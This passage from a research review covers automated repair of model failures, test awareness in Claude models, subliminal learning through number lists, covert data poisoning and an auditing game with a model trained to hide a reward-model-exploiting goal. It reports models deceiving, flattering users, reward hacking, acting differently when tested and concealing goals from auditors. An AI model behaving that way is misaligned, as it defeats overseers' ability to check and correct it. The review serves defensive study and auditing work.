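and then takes the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%, although the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

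According to fuller figures from Chen and colleagues, the share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), with deception at 82%. Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

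### Two winning methods

The deception experiment used Gemma-2-2B. This model answers a factual question correctly when the user asks it neutrally, but may contradict itself if the user offers a tip for a different answer. The winning method first collects the model's own neutral answers, then uses them to build between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples:

- Some combine a question with pressure to answer falsely, followed by the model's neutral answer.
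- Others ask the model to continue a text containing a false statement, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The target is a brief correction followed by the model's own answer.
- A matching set contains the true statement in identical wording, and the target has no correction.
- The rest are neutral questions, ordinary requests and instructions about format, which the model should still obey.

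The true and false versions differ only in the statement itself, so the model cannot succeed by contradicting whatever text it sees. The agent that designed the method did not examine Gemma's activations, but it did draw on earlier research into model internals. That research found that MLP parts hold much of a model's factual knowledge, which the agent used as a reason to train only the attention parts.

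The winning method for sycophancy used activations directly. It steers a copy of the target model, Qwen3.5-2B, away from a direction for sycophantic answers. The steered copy then serves as a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the original model only which word the teacher chose. This method, called distillation, teaches it the probability p that the teacher gave to every possible next word. If q is the original model's probability, a standard measure of the difference is

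Σ p log(p/q), summed over all the words.

Training reduces this difference, so the finished model behaves like the steered one even when it is not steered. The internal edit supplies the training signal, and further training makes the repair.

To see which part mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the search under restrictions. With ordinary fine-tuning and a free choice of data, the agents' best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing distillation as well raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training objective, and some from the steered teacher. But each figure comes from a single search, and the researchers did not test these methods on the hidden benchmark.

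Many methods besides this winner used steering, which appeared in 24% of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed across all ten failures.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The 30 ideas they received covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%.

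Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test or revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic's summary highlights a contrast of 85% against 20% on deception, which compares the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average human idea. The same summary reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

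That proposal was also very similar to the winning method. It trained Gemma to give its neutral answers under pressure, and the researcher justified it partly with evidence from the model's internals. In an earlier experiment, activation patching from a neutral prompt had raised Gemma's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still had the right answer under pressure, so the repair did not need to teach it any facts.

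In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% was measured with the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, not with a hidden benchmark, so it may overstate the improvement.

### How much a good score proves

The agents raised the scores without having to establish what had caused any of the failures, but some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that diagnosis can still be necessary.

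When the researchers let the agents work on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. Using several benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke misconduct and another grades the result from 1 (safe) to 10. The deception method that closed 82% of the benchmark gap lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.7, only a little over a quarter of the possible reduction. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did equally well on Petri. The two measures agreed better for prompt injection, where the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

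A model can also look safer because it has become less useful. In a larger search on GLM-4-32B, an open model, the highest-scoring version reached 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check for such refusals scored 22. In the main experiment, all ten winning methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They still passed because the check allows drops within its margin of error. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

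Two repairs can score similarly even though the fault is easier to bring back after one than after the other. In a small, informal experiment from 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations in which it praised users for correct answers to arithmetic problems. It then agreed with 52% of wrong answers. Inoculation prompting, which here instructed the model during training to agree whatever the user said, reduced this to 5.2%. Training the faulty model to state what should matter in such a conversation reduced it to 1.8%.

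The researchers then told both models always to agree with the user. The inoculated model agreed with wrong answers 97% of the time and the other model 37%. Adding a direction for sycophancy at one layer had a similar effect, raising the rates from zero to 46% and 4% respectively. But the more resistant model also disputed 54% of correct answers, compared with 13% for the untrained model. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one kind of problem, so it doesn't show which method is better. It does show that a model can score low for sycophancy and still become sycophantic again when given a one-sentence instruction.

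### Checking whether the model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass every benchmark described so far. Sonnet 4.5 is an obvious model to check, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the honeypots. The steering test described earlier raised its rate of misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" became more active on honeypots during training. It also describes a scenario in which the unmodified model refused to use private user data marked as off limits. With the feature inhibited, the model used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

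Only part of the improvement was a response to being tested. Even with these features inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. When Anthropic sampled 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model without steering, the features' activity only weakly predicted which responses would be bad. Anthropic adds that a model that behaves better when it notices a test is not necessarily scheming, since noticing the test might simply remind it of its principles.

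For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypot-like training and used conversations in which users face dilemmas, as in Kutasov and colleagues' advice data. By the end of training, the model still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5. But *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* points out that suppressing this awareness had little effect on the model's behaviour. The post tentatively suggests that, with the new data, the model relied less on the thought of being tested to remind it to behave well.

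This is better evidence than a benchmark score that the repair changed why the model behaves well, but it is incomplete. Anthropic steered only the middle layer and did not eliminate the model's remarks about tests, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The honeypots may also not have been the only training component that Anthropic removed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the advice data.

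In the later Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. Opus 4.8 more often mentions being tested than its recent predecessors did, although thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Petri gave the opposite result.

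The internal check also needs to be tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model deliberately trained to behave differently during tests, so the correct result was known. Steering made that model act as it would in real use. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* applied four steering strategies from Anthropic's reports to Kimi-K2.5, an open model, and only one transferred. The direction it used mixed test awareness with harmfulness. Steering along such a direction could itself cause misconduct, the kind of side effect that Google DeepMind's team found hard to rule out.

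## Traits and goals that reading the data does not reveal

In most of the cases so far, someone who read the right training examples could see what was wrong with them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a fault that reading the examples doesn't reveal. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, it came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. In other experiments they passed on misaligned behaviour, or used code and written reasoning instead of numbers. Developers often train models on text written by other models, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2, so a fault could spread this way without anyone intending it.

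### How numbers can carry a preference

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed the original design closely:

1. Give a model a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal. This version is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Keep only answers that consist of positive whole numbers below 1,000 in a consistent format, until there are 30,000 of them.
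3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on these answers without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

After this training, Llama-3.1-8B students named the chosen animal almost every time. One answer from an owl-loving teacher continues a list with 43, 19, 582, 291, 857, which contains nothing for a filter to remove. Cloud and colleagues had language models examine such data and also put many examples into a model's prompt, but neither method identified the animal.

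The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Hadley and Gultepe think the teacher's preference affects the numbers through accidental connections inside one particular model. If the connection were meaningful, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, a different model should be able to learn it too. To test their explanation, they added random noise to the parameters before making both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful connection, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They caution that this doesn't prove that accidental connections drive the effect in unaltered models.

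Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for the case where the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting model. Suppose fine-tuning changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that makes the student imitate the teacher changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

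Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the lists are about. If that change affects the lists at all, the student moves partly towards it. A student with different starting parameters would have a different matrix, K. Even if the two models differed in no other way, the overlap would be η(KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be negative.

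The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's exact output probabilities, but in the experiments the student learns from numbers sampled from the teacher's output. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples.

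### Looking for the trait before training

A trait that can't be read in the lists can also be hard to find in the model's internals. Hadley and Gultepe compared the original model's average activations on 512 of the teacher's lists and 512 ordinary ones, and the difference revealed nothing about the animal. They also examined the model's gradients on the teacher's lists, which gave no useful sign when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt. When a steering vector produced the preference instead, the gradients pointed partly in the same direction as that vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe add that they would probably have missed this signal if they hadn't already known which directions to look for.

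Data attribution doesn't depend on what an example appears to be about, so it might identify examples that transmit a trait even when reading them doesn't reveal it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on three models with three animals each. Their most consistent method was EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions. To measure how well it ranked the data, they trained one student on the highest-ranked tenth and another on the lowest-ranked tenth. They then divided the difference in how often the two students named the animal by the effect of training on all the data. A score of 1 means the two students differ as much as a model trained on all the data differs from an untrained one.

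When EK-FAC ranked individual tokens, it scored between 0.25 and 1.30. When it ranked whole lists, three of the nine combinations of model and animal showed no clear effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, filtering worked well for dogs but much less well for elephants. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for such differences.

A stronger ranking used divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These tokens make up about a tenth of the data, and excluding them from training suppresses most of the transfer. Finding them requires several more teachers with other preferences, and a developer who receives a suspicious dataset is unlikely to have those. EK-FAC needs sample answers that show the unwanted trait, so someone has to know what the trait is before using the method.

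Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to discover the trait without knowing it in advance. They start from a mathematical result. Suppose a model wrote the lists under a system prompt s*. If the same model tries to predict the lists under another prompt s, its average loss is a constant plus a measure of how much its outputs under s differ from those under s*. The loss is therefore lowest for the original prompt, and in principle the data identify it. Their method, called SALVE, searches for an approximation:

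1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and train only these vectors to predict the lists.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it turns the vectors into words.
3. Build the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the lists.

Using lists from four Qwen2.5-7B teacher models prompted to favour an animal, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the original prompts. GPT-5.4-mini also proposed prompts, based on examples from the lists and the scores of earlier attempts, but never named the animal in 20 runs. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, perhaps because a prompt can't reproduce every effect of a change inside the model.

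SALVE needs the model's parameters, but it produces a description of the dataset. A developer can use that description to reject the data before training, without editing the model. SALVE also found the animal in lists that had hardly changed the student's preferences. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the student, the same lists did transfer the preference. So a dataset that appears harmless under one training method may be harmful under another.

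Deliberate poisoning of training data is a more serious worry. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes several forms of covert influence, in which data pass on a bias even though people or a language-model judge can see little or no trace of it. Using a teacher from a different model family would prevent most of the transfer seen with numbers, but it isn't a complete defence. Hu and colleagues cite transfer between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. They also found that certain selections of ordinary preference data made several unrelated models more sycophantic or misaligned. For almost all the models, SALVE produced a prompt that revealed the trait in at least one of three runs, and it hardly ever raised a false alarm on randomly chosen data.

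### The trace left by training

After training, the trait is easier to find inside the student than in the data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the teacher's system prompt shifted its average activations and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They also tried to repair a trained student by resetting its activations along the learned direction to the original model's values, which removed more than half of the behaviour.

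Hadley and Gultepe found no such direction in students of prompted teachers, only in students of steered teachers. The results may disagree because Hadley and Gultepe looked for the direction that appears when someone asks the model about the animal, while Blank and colleagues looked for the shift caused by the system prompt. The two teams also used different models.

It is unclear how much of this applies to companies that train all of a model's parameters. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained small add-on matrices, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this technique produces the effect. But Hu and colleagues made the transfer stronger by training only the full table of vectors that represent the input tokens, so the add-on matrices can't be the only cause.

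### A goal hidden on purpose

A model can also pursue a goal that it has learned to conceal. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" to test whether auditors could discover such a goal in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Part of the model's training text described an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to work out that the model behaved oddly because it was doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

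Four teams took part in the contest. Three had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The contest showed that access matters, but not how much the data and the internals each contributed, because the winning teams had both.

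Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit many times with different tools. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and inspecting internals. It solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions and often stuck to its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

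Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated "semantic search" that led the agents to the revealing text. In that case, the training data supplied the decisive information and the autoencoder made it easier to find.

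### Audits without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that contained none of the invented documents, then had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the target. Anthropic published the success rates for agents without access to the training data.

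| Training data the agents could search | With an NLA | Without an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success | Under 3%, even with other internal tools |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No benefit over searching the text | Searching the text worked well |
| All the training data | Higher success than without one | Less success than with the pretraining text alone |

In a typical success without the data, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The NLA could produce such descriptions because it started as a copy of the target model and so had the same learned knowledge. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the odd habits. It did not reliably raise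 the success rate, with or without the data.

Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining text because they expected the fault to come from later training and searched mainly there. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. For this fault, a well-aimed search of the data worked better than the NLA.

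Some choices in the experiment also favoured internal analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA near the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also widened the grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals could count as proof. This was reasonable, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results hard to compare with Bricken and colleagues' 13%. Even with an NLA, more than five in six audits without access to the data failed, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

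An auditor without the training data has other options, though asking the model directly isn't a promising one. In a simple baseline test in *Split Personality Training* (2026), an open copy of the target, built on Llama 3.3 70B, never admitted to exploiting reward models when questioned. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the same copy's output probabilities with those of the model before the special training. The words that had become more likely, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", were related to at least a third of the 52 preferences. This method needs an earlier version of the model but doesn't require interpreting the model's activations.

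### Are planted traits too easy to find?

Researchers planted both the animal preferences and the hidden goal, and planted traits may leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, including some trained on false facts, on bad advice and on number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. For each model, they averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They converted this average into related words and used it to steer the model.

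An agent that saw the results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that did not see the results succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent discovered the preference for cats in the model trained on number lists without asking it any questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme even when processing unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces. When there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming only the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An internal method that succeeds on planted traits might therefore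 fail on a fault that arose in normal training.

Mixing in other data can weaken the fault as well as its trace, but it does not always do so. Hu and colleagues replaced more and more of the teacher's number lists with unrelated ones, and the student's preference for an animal faded at about the same point as SALVE's ability to name that animal. With the false facts, mixing weakened both the model's belief and the traces in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B the belief survived much better than the traces did.

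The hidden-goal model is also a harder test than most of the 33, because it learned from a broader mixture of text and was then trained to conceal its goal. If its traces had been as clear as theirs, the general-purpose sparse autoencoder should have helped more. But the model still learned its goal from invented documents, which may have made it easier to audit. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours implanted in different ways. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, and stronger training in concealment made audits harder. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

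Faults that nobody planted are the best answer to the objection. Xiao and Aranguri used activations to trace the OLMo 2 fault to real preference data, and Anthropic used an NLA to investigate Claude's replies in the wrong language. In both cases, though, people had already noticed the symptom, whereas the auditors in the hidden-goal game had to find the odd behaviour as well as its cause.

The game may also make data searches look more effective than they are. Its training text contained documents that described the reward-model preferences outright, so an agent needed only the right search term to find them. Anthropic points out that in practice the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible for the problem.
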